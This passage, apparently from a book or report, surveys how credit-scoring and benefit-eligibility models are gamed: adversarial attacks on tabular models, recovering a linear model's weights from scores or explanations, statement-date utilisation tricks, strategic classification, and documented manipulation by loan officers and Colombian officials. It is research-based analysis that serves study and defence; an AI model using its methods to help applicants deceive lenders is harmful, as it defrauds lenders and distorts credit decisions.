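Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be a feature of the input, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. Training only for accuracy does not favor robust features over other useful ones, so the model uses both.

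"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows experimentally that fragile features are predictive. Each training image was altered very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and was then relabelled as that class. To a person, a picture of a dog now had the wrong label, such as "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63% of unaltered test images correctly, on a task with ten classes. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns that the alterations had added. In another experiment, the training images were rebuilt to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network.

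Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability does not come from any particular class of model. They accept that it can also have other causes, and cite adversarial examples that exploit no predictive feature.

In credit, the equivalent of a fragile feature is one that predicts default but is easy for an applicant to change, such as card utilisation on the statement date. Logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks will all use it if it improves their accuracy. On this view, a lender gains more from replacing or restricting such features than from changing the type of model. Ilyas and colleagues also expect an attack designed for one model to work on others, because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

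### Three models on the same loans

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* compares linear and nonlinear models directly. Researchers at the University of Twente used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, to train logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network designed for tables. The three models ranked borrowers almost equally well, with ROC AUCs between 0.901 and 0.905. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. The similar scores suggest that the best boundary in these data is close to linear, which would leave a nonlinear model little room to resist manipulation better.

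The attackers knew each model completely but could change only what an applicant might plausibly misreport. The gradient attacks, which follow the slope of the model, could change annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the card balance and card utilisation. The researchers scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.1. The attackers tried to make borrowers who had defaulted look like borrowers who would repay. The table shows recall, the share of defaulters that each model identified.

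| Model | No attack | Gradient attack | DeepFool | DeepFool, averaged over several data splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.561 |
| Neural network | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.644 |
| Transformer | 0.759 | 0.656 | 0.505 | 0.602 |

The gradient attack caused logistic regression to miss about 1,300 more of the roughly 12,300 defaulters in each test set. Logistic regression lost the most recall of the three models, but only slightly more than the transformer. Random corruption that pushed a tenth of the values to their extremes reduced recall by only 0.02 to 0.03 in all three, so the direction of the changes mattered more than their size.

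The researchers also ran a gradient attack in 40 small steps, recalculating the slope each time. For logistic regression the result was identical, as theory predicts. For the other two models, recall differed by at most 0.001. Each of the four features evidently moved the score in much the same direction across the permitted range, so the attacker gained almost nothing from the extra search that nonlinear models can require.

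DeepFool looks for the nearest point on the boundary by treating the model as linear at each step, and it has no fixed limit on the size of the change. It did the most damage to the transformer and hardly any to the neural network. But the network's recall was higher under DeepFool, at 0.751, than under the limited attack. DeepFool must therefore have missed changes that would have worked, so 0.751 is not a good measure of how well the network resists attack. The ranking of the models is also unstable, since logistic regression did worst when the results were averaged over several ways of splitting the data.

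On loans from a second platform, Prosper, the order reversed. The gradient attack reduced the ROC AUC of logistic regression from 0.702 to 0.666, that of the transformer from 0.711 to 0.643 and that of the neural network from 0.698 to 0.588. DeepFool reduced the neural network's to 0.545, barely better than guessing, and the other two to about 0.64. The Prosper test sets were much smaller, with about 3,900 loans each against 62,600, but the neural network's larger drop is well beyond the variation between them. The researchers say their main patterns carried over to Prosper, which is true of their findings on defensive training but not of which model is the most fragile.

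They also caution that their attacks are simplified and ignore borrowers' incentives, lenders' checks and some limits on what is feasible, and that results may differ with other lenders' data. A change of 0.1, which is a tenth of a feature's range, may also be large. In the raw Lending Club file, the median income was 64,000 and the highest was 8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values, but a tenth of the remaining range could still be a large raise for an ordinary borrower.

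### Other attacks on credit models

Before the Twente study, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) had attacked a credit model in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*. They trained a neural network on 421,095 Lending Club applications to predict the grade, from A to G, that determines a borrower's interest rate. Moving to the next grade could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. The network was right 94% of the time, but average changes of 1.3% per feature were enough to make it misclassify 95% of applications. Changing only the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income also worked quite well, and the researchers point out that a borrower could do this by rounding. But the 95% figure overstates what a borrower could achieve, because the attack could alter all 44 numerical features, including the credit score, and any wrong grade counted as a success.

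The strength of the attack can matter as much as the model. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five neural networks on Lending Club data against two older attacks and a new one that accounts for the logical rules in loan records. The table gives the percentage of loans that a model correctly rejected.

| Network | No attack | Older attacks (more damaging of the two) | New attack |
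|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 |
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.2 | 27.1 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 |

Tests using only the older attacks would have suggested that all five networks were safe. The new attack showed that their resistance ranged from almost none to considerable, a far wider gap than the Twente study found between linear and nonlinear models. STG, the most resistant network, learns which inputs to use and which to ignore. This fits the idea that fragile features cause the vulnerability, though one network is weak evidence.

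Newer models have not done better. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two large pre-trained networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict new cases without further training. Under a stronger version of the same attack on the Lending Club data, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell to 8.5% and TabICL's to 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG. Training on altered examples raised STG's accuracy to 81.5%. This improvement supports the more modest part of Goodfellow's argument, that nonlinear models can become robust if trained for it.

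#### Boosted trees

For most lenders, the comparison with boosted trees matters more than the one with neural networks. A tree's output is flat around most applicants and jumps at certain values, much like a scorecard with bins. An attack that follows the slope fails where the output is flat. But Djilani and colleagues found that records altered to fool a pre-trained network often fooled boosted trees and random forests too. An attacker can therefore follow the slope of a substitute model and use the altered records against the trees.

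Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, attacked boosted trees directly and reported 1.97 times as much damage to models of loans from volatile markets as to models of loans from calm ones. This evidence is weak because the models ranked borrowers perfectly before the attack, which nobody can do from an application alone, so the inputs probably included information recorded after the loan was made. The attack also estimated slopes by changing each feature by 0.0001, which would usually leave a tree's output unchanged.

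None of these studies ran the same attack on logistic regression and boosted trees using the same loans, so they don't directly compare the two models most lenders choose between.

#### A benchmark outside credit

The best evidence that linear models are more vulnerable comes from *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks, two of them transformers. It used 11 datasets, none of them about credit. On the eight datasets with only numerical features, logistic regression was consistently the most vulnerable, often failing suddenly once the permitted change reached a certain size. On the datasets that also contained categories, attacks on the transformers needed larger changes than attacks on the other models.

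Their measure of success exaggerates the difference because it also counts cases that a model gets wrong without any attack. On one physics dataset, logistic regression was already wrong 36% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for the networks. The altered records were generally furthest from the originals for logistic regression, which seems to suggest that it was harder to attack. But the researchers measured this with a fixed allowance of 0.3 per feature, and on a linear model the simple gradient attack uses all of it even when less would do. With 11 features, the greatest possible distance is 0.3 × √11, or 0.99, so the 0.89 measured for logistic regression on one such dataset mostly reflects the size of the allowance.

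For one transformer, allowing the attack to make larger changes sometimes made it less successful. A larger allowance permits every change that a smaller one does, so the attack must have failed to find some that worked. He et al. suggest the cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to the boundary even though it is as close as ever. This problem can't arise with a linear model, because a lender can calculate each applicant's exact distance from the boundary, whereas a failed attack on a neural network does not prove that the applicant is far from it.

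### What limits an attack on credit data

A loan file has fewer inputs than an image, so small changes add up to less. Its features must also follow rules, which Simonetto and colleagues divide into four kinds. Some features are fixed, such as the date of a past default. Some have upper and lower bounds, and some must be whole numbers or categories. Others depend on each other, as a monthly instalment depends on the loan amount, the interest rate and the term.

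Attacks borrowed from image recognition often break these rules. In the benchmark by He and colleagues, gradient attacks on logistic regression altered 40% to 52% of the columns that record categories. Such a column might contain a 1 if the person is married and a 0 if not. An attack allowed to change each value by up to 0.3 can turn the 0 into 0.3, which matches neither category. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, every record these attacks produced was a statistical outlier, so a simple check for unusual combinations could have caught them.

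Rules can also make a model look safer than it is. Simonetto and colleagues tested their five networks on internet traffic data with 360 rules, and the new gradient attack did not reduce any network's accuracy. They then added a search that repeatedly alters records and keeps the most promising ones, and the accuracy of at least one network fell by about 96 percentage points.

A linear model gives less protection of this kind. If the rules for permitted changes are also linear, an attacker can find the best one by linear programming, which takes a computer an instant for a file of this size. Features that are whole numbers or categories complicate the calculation, but if only a few features can be changed, the attacker can often try every combination.

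Links between features can even help the applicant. Suppose the applicant in the loan example earns 5,000 a month and pays 1,500 towards debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. Overstating income by 1,130 also lowers the ratio to 24.5%. The higher income adds 0.28 to the score and the lower ratio adds 0.37, giving the missing 0.65. If the ratio had not changed, the applicant would have had to overstate income by 2,600.

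The Twente attack treated income and the debt-to-income ratio as independent, so it could produce files in which the two contradict each other. A lender that recalculates the ratio would notice the contradiction, but it would need outside evidence, such as a payslip or tax record, to detect a false income used consistently throughout the file. Simonetto and colleagues note that manual checks can stop attacks that get past a model. A clerk can compare the stated income with a payslip whether the lender uses a scorecard or a neural network.

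## How an explanation tells applicants what to change

A lender can detect a false income by checking a payslip, but many changes that raise a score are real, such as lowering a card balance. To find out which changes to make, a refused applicant can start with the lender's reasons for the refusal. If the model is linear and the explanation is faithful, those reasons come from the same weights that determine the most effective attack. The weights are the same for everyone, so the applicant can also pass the advice on to others. If the model's slope varied from case to case, that advice could be wrong for someone with a different file.

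### Working out the weights

Suppose the lender in the loan example sends the refused applicant the contribution of each feature, but not the weights. Card utilisation contributed −0.27, and the applicant's utilisation was 0.3 standard deviations above average, so its weight is −0.27/0.3, or −0.9. The same division gives the weights on income, the debt-to-income ratio and length of credit history. The only weight the applicant can't calculate is the one on late payments, because their record is average and contributes zero.

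Reason codes without numbers reveal only the signs of two or three weights and the order of the contributions. But the signs alone are enough to determine the best changes to those features when each feature has its own limit on changes.

Numerical scores are enough to recover a linear model, even if the lender gives no reasons. A model with d features has d weights and a constant to find, and each score supplies one equation, so d + 1 scores can be enough. In the loan example, a file that is average on every feature scores b, the constant. Raising only income by one standard deviation adds the weight on income to the score. Doing the same for each of the other features gives their weights, so six files reveal the whole model. Any other six files also work, unless they all satisfy a single linear equation, as they would if every file showed the same income. Tramèr and co-authors described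 this attack in 2016. It also works on a logistic regression that reports probabilities, since the attacker can convert each probability back into a score.

A scorecard that divides each criterion into ranges has more unknowns, since each range has its own points. For twelve criteria with five ranges each, an attacker would need 49 scores.

If the lender reveals only approvals and refusals, the attack takes longer. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that an attacker can still get close to the smallest successful change in a manageable number of tries. The attacker can take an approved file and a refused one, submit the file halfway between them, and keep halving the gap that contains the boundary. Ten tries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The attacker then raises income by one standard deviation and searches in the same way for the rise in utilisation that cancels it. If that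 rise is 0.56 standard deviations, the weight on utilisation is 1.8 times as large as the weight on income and has the opposite sign. With five features, this takes about 50 decisions, whereas six scores would be enough if the lender revealed them. The decisions reveal only the ratios between the weights and the constant, but these are enough to find the boundary and the shortest way across it.

A lender would probably notice 50 nearly identical applications from one person. But a broker sees the results of many genuine applications, and borrowers can pool their own results. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) mentions an attempt to reconstruct SCHUFA's score by crowdsourcing. Such efforts are harder than the algebra alone, because outsiders may not know which features the model uses or how the lender measures them.

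### One change with three names

The lender could also tell the applicant, "We would have approved you if your card utilisation had been 22 points lower." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. If 22 points is the smallest sufficient change, the applicant also learns a point on the decision boundary. Suppose the lender adds that a debt-to-income ratio 10 points lower would have been just enough on its own. The two changes then have the same effect on the score, so the applicant can work out the ratio between the two weights.

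An adversarial example for this applicant could be exactly the same file, with utilisation 22 points lower. So could the result of recourse, which Ustun and his co-authors define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control. All three can come from the same calculation:

minimise cost(δ) subject to w·(x + δ) + b ≥ 0, with δ among the permitted changes.

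An attacker looking for an adversarial example usually tries to minimize the size of the change or the risk of detection. The search for recourse minimizes the applicant's effort and excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger. A counterfactual explanation may include changes that aren't feasible.

The important difference is whether the applicant also becomes more likely to repay. With an adversarial example, the applicant does not, so the model's new decision is wrong, or right only by luck. A counterfactual explanation doesn't require repayment to become more likely, and neither does recourse as Ustun and his co-authors define it, so a lender that offers recourse may be offering a way to game the model.

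They wrote a program that lists the easiest combinations of changes that would reverse a refusal, and ran it on a logistic regression trained to predict financial distress. For one 28-year-old, the listed changes included raising card utilisation from 35.89% to 36.63% and going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. On German loan data, several combinations included getting a telephone. Each change would help raise the score, but it is hard to believe that a telephone or a late payment makes anybody a better risk.

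#### Applicants with no way to change the decision

Some applicants cannot reverse a linear model's decision. In another test, Ustun and colleagues trained models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, using different strengths of L1 penalty, which pushes some weights to exactly zero. With weak penalties, everyone who was refused could reverse the decision. Stronger penalties removed features that people could change, so some could no longer reverse a refusal, although the models' accuracy hardly differed. Among those who still could, the median person had to change at least one feature by 39 percentile points, up from 20. The others could not because of a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

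The training data also affect how much an applicant must change. When Ustun and his co-authors left people under 35 out of the training data for the financial-distress model, the median young adult needed to move a feature by at least 66 percentile points, compared with 14 when they included everyone.

A lender that wants to prevent gaming might prefer features that nobody can change, and the researchers accept that such features can make a model more robust to manipulation. But an honest applicant who is refused because of these features can't do anything to change the decision.

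### Gaming and improvement

Suppose the applicant owes 3,000 on a card with a limit of 6,000, so utilisation is 50%. The table shows three ways to reduce it to 28%, which is enough for approval.

| What the applicant does | Balance and limit on the statement date | Balance a month later | Likely effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1,320 just before the statement date and borrows it again | 1,680 of 6,000 | 3,000 | Little or none |
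| Gets a higher limit | 3,000 of 10,700 | 3,000 | Unclear |
| Pays off 1,320 for good | 1,680 of 6,000 | 1,680 | Probably better |

The model can't distinguish these cases if its only input is utilisation on the statement date. Paying down the card for a few days is close to pure gaming, since the applicant soon owes as much as before. However, somebody who can find 1,320 at short notice may be a better risk than somebody who can't. If mostly such people use the trick, the lower figure is still some evidence of lower risk.

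Raising the limit, as in Lipton's example, is by itself gaming too. But if the card company checked the applicant's income first, the new limit contains real information. The higher limit also lets the applicant borrow another 7,700, which could eventually make default more likely.

Clearing the debt for good is the standard example of improvement, but the score may exaggerate its effect. The weight of −0.9 on utilisation reflects how repayment differed between past borrowers with high and low utilisation. Some of that difference may arise because careful people both keep their balances low and repay their loans, and paying off a card does not make anyone more careful. If the debt itself accounts for half of the weight, paying it off raises the score by 0.65 but the true log-odds of repayment by only about 0.33. If the money comes from the applicant's only emergency savings, the true effect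 could be even smaller.

Whether a change is an improvement or gaming therefore depends on what it causes. Let c list the effect of a real change in each feature on the log-odds of repayment. A real change δ moves the score by w·δ and the true log-odds by c·δ. It is an improvement if c·δ is positive, and gaming if the score rises while c·δ is zero or negative. Requesting a higher limit is truthful and legal but may still be gaming. In the model of Vilucchio and colleagues, the correct weights determine the outcome, so w approaches c as the estimates improve. In lending, however, the weights that predict best can differ from c no matter how many borrowers the lender has data on.

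A lender can check whether its model encourages applicants to improve or to game it. Ustun and his co-authors suggest comparing the easiest way to get approved by changing only features that affect repayment with the easiest way when applicants can also change features that are simple to manipulate. If gaming the model is much easier, applicants have little reason to improve.

The main result of *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* is that wherever any reasonable published rule can lead people to put effort into real improvement, a simple linear one can too. The obstacle in the card example is the choice of feature, not linearity. No weight on statement-date utilisation will make applicants clear their debt if borrowing the money for a week costs less and gives the same score. Average utilisation over a year would work better, because a one-week repayment barely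 changes it.

### Scoring as a game

When choosing its rule, the lender can anticipate how applicants will respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) models this as a game. The lender moves first and publishes its rule. Each applicant then weighs the value of approval against the money and effort needed to change their features, and makes the least demanding change that would get them approved, if approval is worth it. The lender wants a rule that gives the right decisions after everyone has responded.

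Suppose approval is worth 200 to every applicant in the loan example, and the cheapest way to raise the score is to lower utilisation, which costs 200 per standard deviation. Since the weight on utilisation is −0.9, each applicant can raise their score by up to 0.9 without spending more than approval is worth. The refused applicant needs an increase of 0.65, which costs 144, and so gets the loan.

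If the lender raises the cut-off from 0 to 0.9, it approves exactly the people it would have approved without gaming, so its accuracy fully recovers. An applicant whose original score is −0.65 can reach only 0.25, which is no longer enough. But good applicants now have to pay for changes that benefit nobody. One with an original score of 0.3 must spend 133 to get the same decision as before.

This remedy works only because everyone faces the same costs. If lowering utilisation costs some people 400 per standard deviation, they can raise their scores by only 0.45, and those with an original score of 0.3 are wrongly refused. Others who pay only 100 per standard deviation can get approved with an original score of −0.2. After the changes, a person with a high score may be a good risk or may just find gaming easy.

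Hardt and his co-authors proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable when costs are unrestricted, but they also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost. To use any such method, a lender needs to know what each change costs applicants, and it can't get those figures from theory.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured these costs and tested a rule based on them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that imitated those of digital lenders, who score applicants by how they use their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what a linear model predicted about them, such as their income.

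In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the researchers paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, which accounts for manipulation, and either disclosed the rule or kept it hidden. The standard rule came from LASSO, a linear regression with an L1 penalty.

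An appendix on the American Economic Association's website, dated August 2026, shows what participants were told in the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). In one example, they would get 200 shillings, minus 1 shilling for every 10 texts they sent, minus another shilling for every 10 texts they sent or received in the evening, plus 5 shillings for every 10 calls they made. They could also move sliders to see how different behaviour would change the payment. This explains a linear model completely, and a lender could give an applicant the same kind of explanation.

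*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), an October 2025 version of the paper, has the fullest results. The table gives the typical gap, in dollars, between what a participant received and what they should have received given their real characteristics.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead gave an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule. The 2020 version reported 8% instead of 9.3%, but it pooled only three predicted characteristics and had about 230 weekly observations with hidden rules, compared with 1,344 in the later version. The 23% and 9.3% estimates are still imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%, respectively.

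When the rule was hidden, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in participants' behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. People who tried to look like high earners without further guidance tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the model rewarded the opposite. In lending, the signs of the main weights are easier to guess, so hiding them would probably protect a lender less.

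The experiment differs from lending in other ways too. The stakes were a few dollars a week, and the researchers discussed with participants beforehand how to change each behaviour. Phone use also predicted the characteristics poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income, so the 23% may not apply to a good credit model. Above all, every change was gaming by design, because sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income. In credit, some applicants would respond to a disclosed rule by becoming more creditworthy, which would reduce the damage.

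#### How the robust rule sets its weights

Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a feature rises with the square of the change, so moving feature j by an amount a costs ½cⱼa², where cⱼ measures how hard the feature is to change. A person who earns wⱼ per unit will keep changing the feature until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a = wⱼ/cⱼ. In their experiment, they estimated c, measured in cents, at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. A payment of one cent per unit would therefore lead a typical participant to change their outgoing texts by about 29 a week, but their outgoing calls by only about two.

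Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. The robust method chooses those that will fit best after people respond, by minimising the average of

(y − b − w·(x + C⁻¹w))²

where y is the correct payment, x is normal behaviour and C⁻¹w is the list of changes wⱼ/cⱼ that the weights themselves will cause. The weights thus appear twice, once as predictors and once as incentives.

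Manipulation does harm when some people can change a feature more easily than others. If everyone could change it equally easily, the feature would not lose weight, because everyone's score would rise by the same amount and the lender could subtract that amount from the constant. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

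The simplest case has one feature, with a standard deviation of 1 and a best ordinary weight of 1. Let s be the standard deviation of 1/c across people, and suppose that it is unrelated to x. Apart from the part that nobody could predict, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + s²w⁴

With s = 1, keeping the ordinary weight and dropping the feature both give an error of 1. A weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29. A lender that bans easily changed features can therefore do as badly as one that ignores gaming, because it discards useful information.

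The rules for predicting income show the same pattern.

| Feature | Cost of changing it (c) | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Outgoing calls | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The weight on outgoing texts fell by almost three quarters, whereas the weight on outgoing calls, which are much harder to change, fell by only 13%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its advantage was statistically significant only across all the predicted characteristics together, not for income alone.

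Ordinary penalties on large weights do not protect a model from manipulation. In one simulation by Björkegren and his co-authors, LASSO dropped the feature that was hard to manipulate and kept the easy one, which predicted slightly better in clean data. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) similarly shows that penalised regressions become biased when people later change their inputs at a known cost.

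Retraining the model on the altered data may not help either. In a simulation designed to make manipulation very damaging, ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded to the model. With repeated retraining, the model alternated between relying heavily on the feature that was easiest to manipulate and almost ignoring it, and its error stayed above 1,000, compared with 6.9 for the robust rule.

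The robust method also requires a lender to keep using the smaller weights it promised. Once applicants have responded to those weights, the new data will often suggest that larger ones would predict better. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, use credit scores as an example of a market in which nobody may be able to commit to smaller weights, because each lender gains from using all the information available at the time.

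Few lenders could run an experiment like this one to estimate how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren and his co-authors also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to each incentive, but estimates based on these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations, these estimates still improved the rule for income substantially, but they made the rule for intelligence very slightly worse. The method also ignores whether a change is a real improvement, so a lender that applied it to debt repayments might reduce the weight on a feature because borrowers can change it easily, even if the change would make them more likely to repay.

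### Faithful explanations that reveal less

A lender could disclose less about its model's weights instead of adjusting them. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose a way to do this without giving false explanations. They mainly worry that competitors could copy a model from its explanations, but the same information would also help applicants game it.

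Their method is for models made of if-then rules. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with an income below 5,000. The lender tells a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people with an income below 5,000 who are 20 or younger. This explanation is true, since the model refuses everyone in that group, but it conceals that income alone was enough. The program adds conditions that fit the applicant and as few other people in the lender's data as possible, so each explanation reveals little about how the model treats anybody else. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it.

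Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, of 10,459, 1,000 and 480 people, with up to three added conditions. Simulated attackers submitted 2,000 applications and trained a copy of the model on the answers. On the two larger datasets, the copies generally matched the original less well when the lender added conditions than when it stated the bare rule. In some tests, the added conditions protected the model almost as well as giving no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset.

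The researchers also compared their explanations with LIME's, treating each explanation as a rule for refusing people. LIME's rules would have refused about 20%, 16% and 3% of the people the models accepted in the three datasets, while the researchers' rules would have refused none. This accuracy also helps attackers, who can build the explanations directly into their copy of the model. When attackers altered one feature at a time, the new method sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 applications.

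Zhong and her co-authors say that a scorecard with bins can be converted into if-then rules, but for applicants near the cut-off those rules would be long. A rule that explains the refusal in the loan example has to mention length of credit history, because someone with the same debts and income but a history two standard deviations longer than average would get the loan. The rule may have to mention every other feature as well, which would leave the applicant with a long list and no indication of what mattered most.

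A more serious objection is that the added conditions can mislead the person who was refused. The 19-year-old might reasonably wait two years and apply again, only to get the same answer. If the lender had recorded the wrong age, correcting it would change nothing, but the applicant could not know that from the explanation. An explanation that states what the model used would not mention age. Zhong and her co-authors reply that the lender could split the income rule into one for people aged 20 or younger and one for everyone else, without changing any decisions. The explanation would then quote one of the model's rules exactly. This is logically correct, but it would also let a lender make almost any fact about an applicant part of the stated reason.

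The researchers say their explanations help people check their data, appeal, or improve their situation. They also say the method does not aim to provide recourse, because telling someone which change would work reveals which features the model uses. In their view, recourse is also often impossible, lenders can't know how hard a change would be for an applicant, and the law requires only reasons. By contrast, Ustun and his co-authors argue that models should provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, including in lending.

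Withholding the weights makes gaming harder, but it also denies honest applicants the information they need to find an error or decide which debt to pay off first. The Kenya results suggest that a lender can avoid much of this conflict by preparing its model for disclosure, at least when it can estimate how easily people can change each feature.

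## Manipulated inputs in mortgages, consumer credit and public benefits

In the Kenya experiment, people changed their own behaviour to suit a rule that researchers had explained to them. In practice, someone other than the person being assessed often changes the data. In the two best-documented cases, bank employees altered loan applications and local officials altered poverty survey records. Neither group relied on the reasons lenders give refused applicants.

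### Loan officers who try again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers all 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system refused the loan. The officer could not overrule the refusal, but could change the details and request another rating. Officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application.

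At least the last step of the rating was linear. The bank added a constant and five part scores, then converted the total into a probability of default with the same formula as logistic regression. The part scores covered the applicant's credit bureau score, savings account, existing loans, finances, and personal details such as age and sex.

In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow 4,000 euros. The officer entered a monthly income of 1,900 and debts of 23,000, and the rating was one step too low to pass. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of 19,000, which failed, so they went back to 10,000 and made the loan. Two of the main ratios behind the finance score, assets to debts and income after costs to debts, have debts in the denominator. Entering 10,000 instead of 23,000 more than doubled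 both, so a single false entry improved two inputs to the score.

The officers had a financial reason to do this, because their bonus of up to a quarter of their salary depended on the volume of loans they made and not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one step, so officers had little reason to improve a rating further once the applicant was across the cut-off.

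In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 and left the officers' targets unchanged. Applications with a first rating of 12, which would previously have passed, then averaged 0.83 more attempts than before. By the last attempt, applications that had failed at first had improved by 0.61 steps, compared with 0.02 for those that had passed at once. Only the finance score changed significantly. It rose by an average of 0.188 for the applications that had failed at first, which by the bank's formula lowers the odds of default by about 17%.

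Some of these changes must have been honest corrections. Berg and his co-authors used defaults in the first 12 months to distinguish those from manipulation.

| Final rating | Defaults after one or two attempts | Defaults after more than two |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the cut-off until December 2008 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The number of attempts made almost no difference to default rates among loans rated two steps better than the cut-off, where officers had no need to manipulate anything. The first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. If officers had been correcting genuine errors, the change should have made the rating more accurate. Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had spent less time on each attempt. Berg, Puri and Rocholl estimate in the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives,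 Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that people manipulate linear scores, but not that linear scores are unusually easy to manipulate. The officers did not need to know the weights, because the system graded every attempt. Boosted trees or a neural network would have allowed the same trial and error, and a linear score at most shortened the search.

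### A poverty score whose formula got out

From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted sum of answers about housing, utilities, education and household members, so it worked like a credit scorecard. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.

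*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just above it, and this sharp break grew over the following years. The same formula produces no such break when applied to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score.

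Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched, so in most places somebody had changed the answers rather than the scores. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below 47. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods supposedly gave interviews on a single day and all scored 31. Their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

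The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before a vote, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for support. The researchers roughly estimate that the scores of about three million people were changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

The timing suggests that revealing the formula caused much of the manipulation, but demand for low scores was also growing around then, because families were learning that an interview alone did not entitle them to anything. Until 1998, local politicians seem to have held extra interviews before elections instead. Municipal staff also had the program that calculated the scores, so even without the pamphlet they could have tried out different answers, as the loan officers did.

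A formula that adds up points makes it easy to see which answers to change, but an official who can enter the same answers for 45,000 people could manipulate scores under any published rule. Some officials changed the scores directly instead of the answers. Four municipalities had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that documents individuals manipulating the second version as well.

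### Renting someone else's credit history

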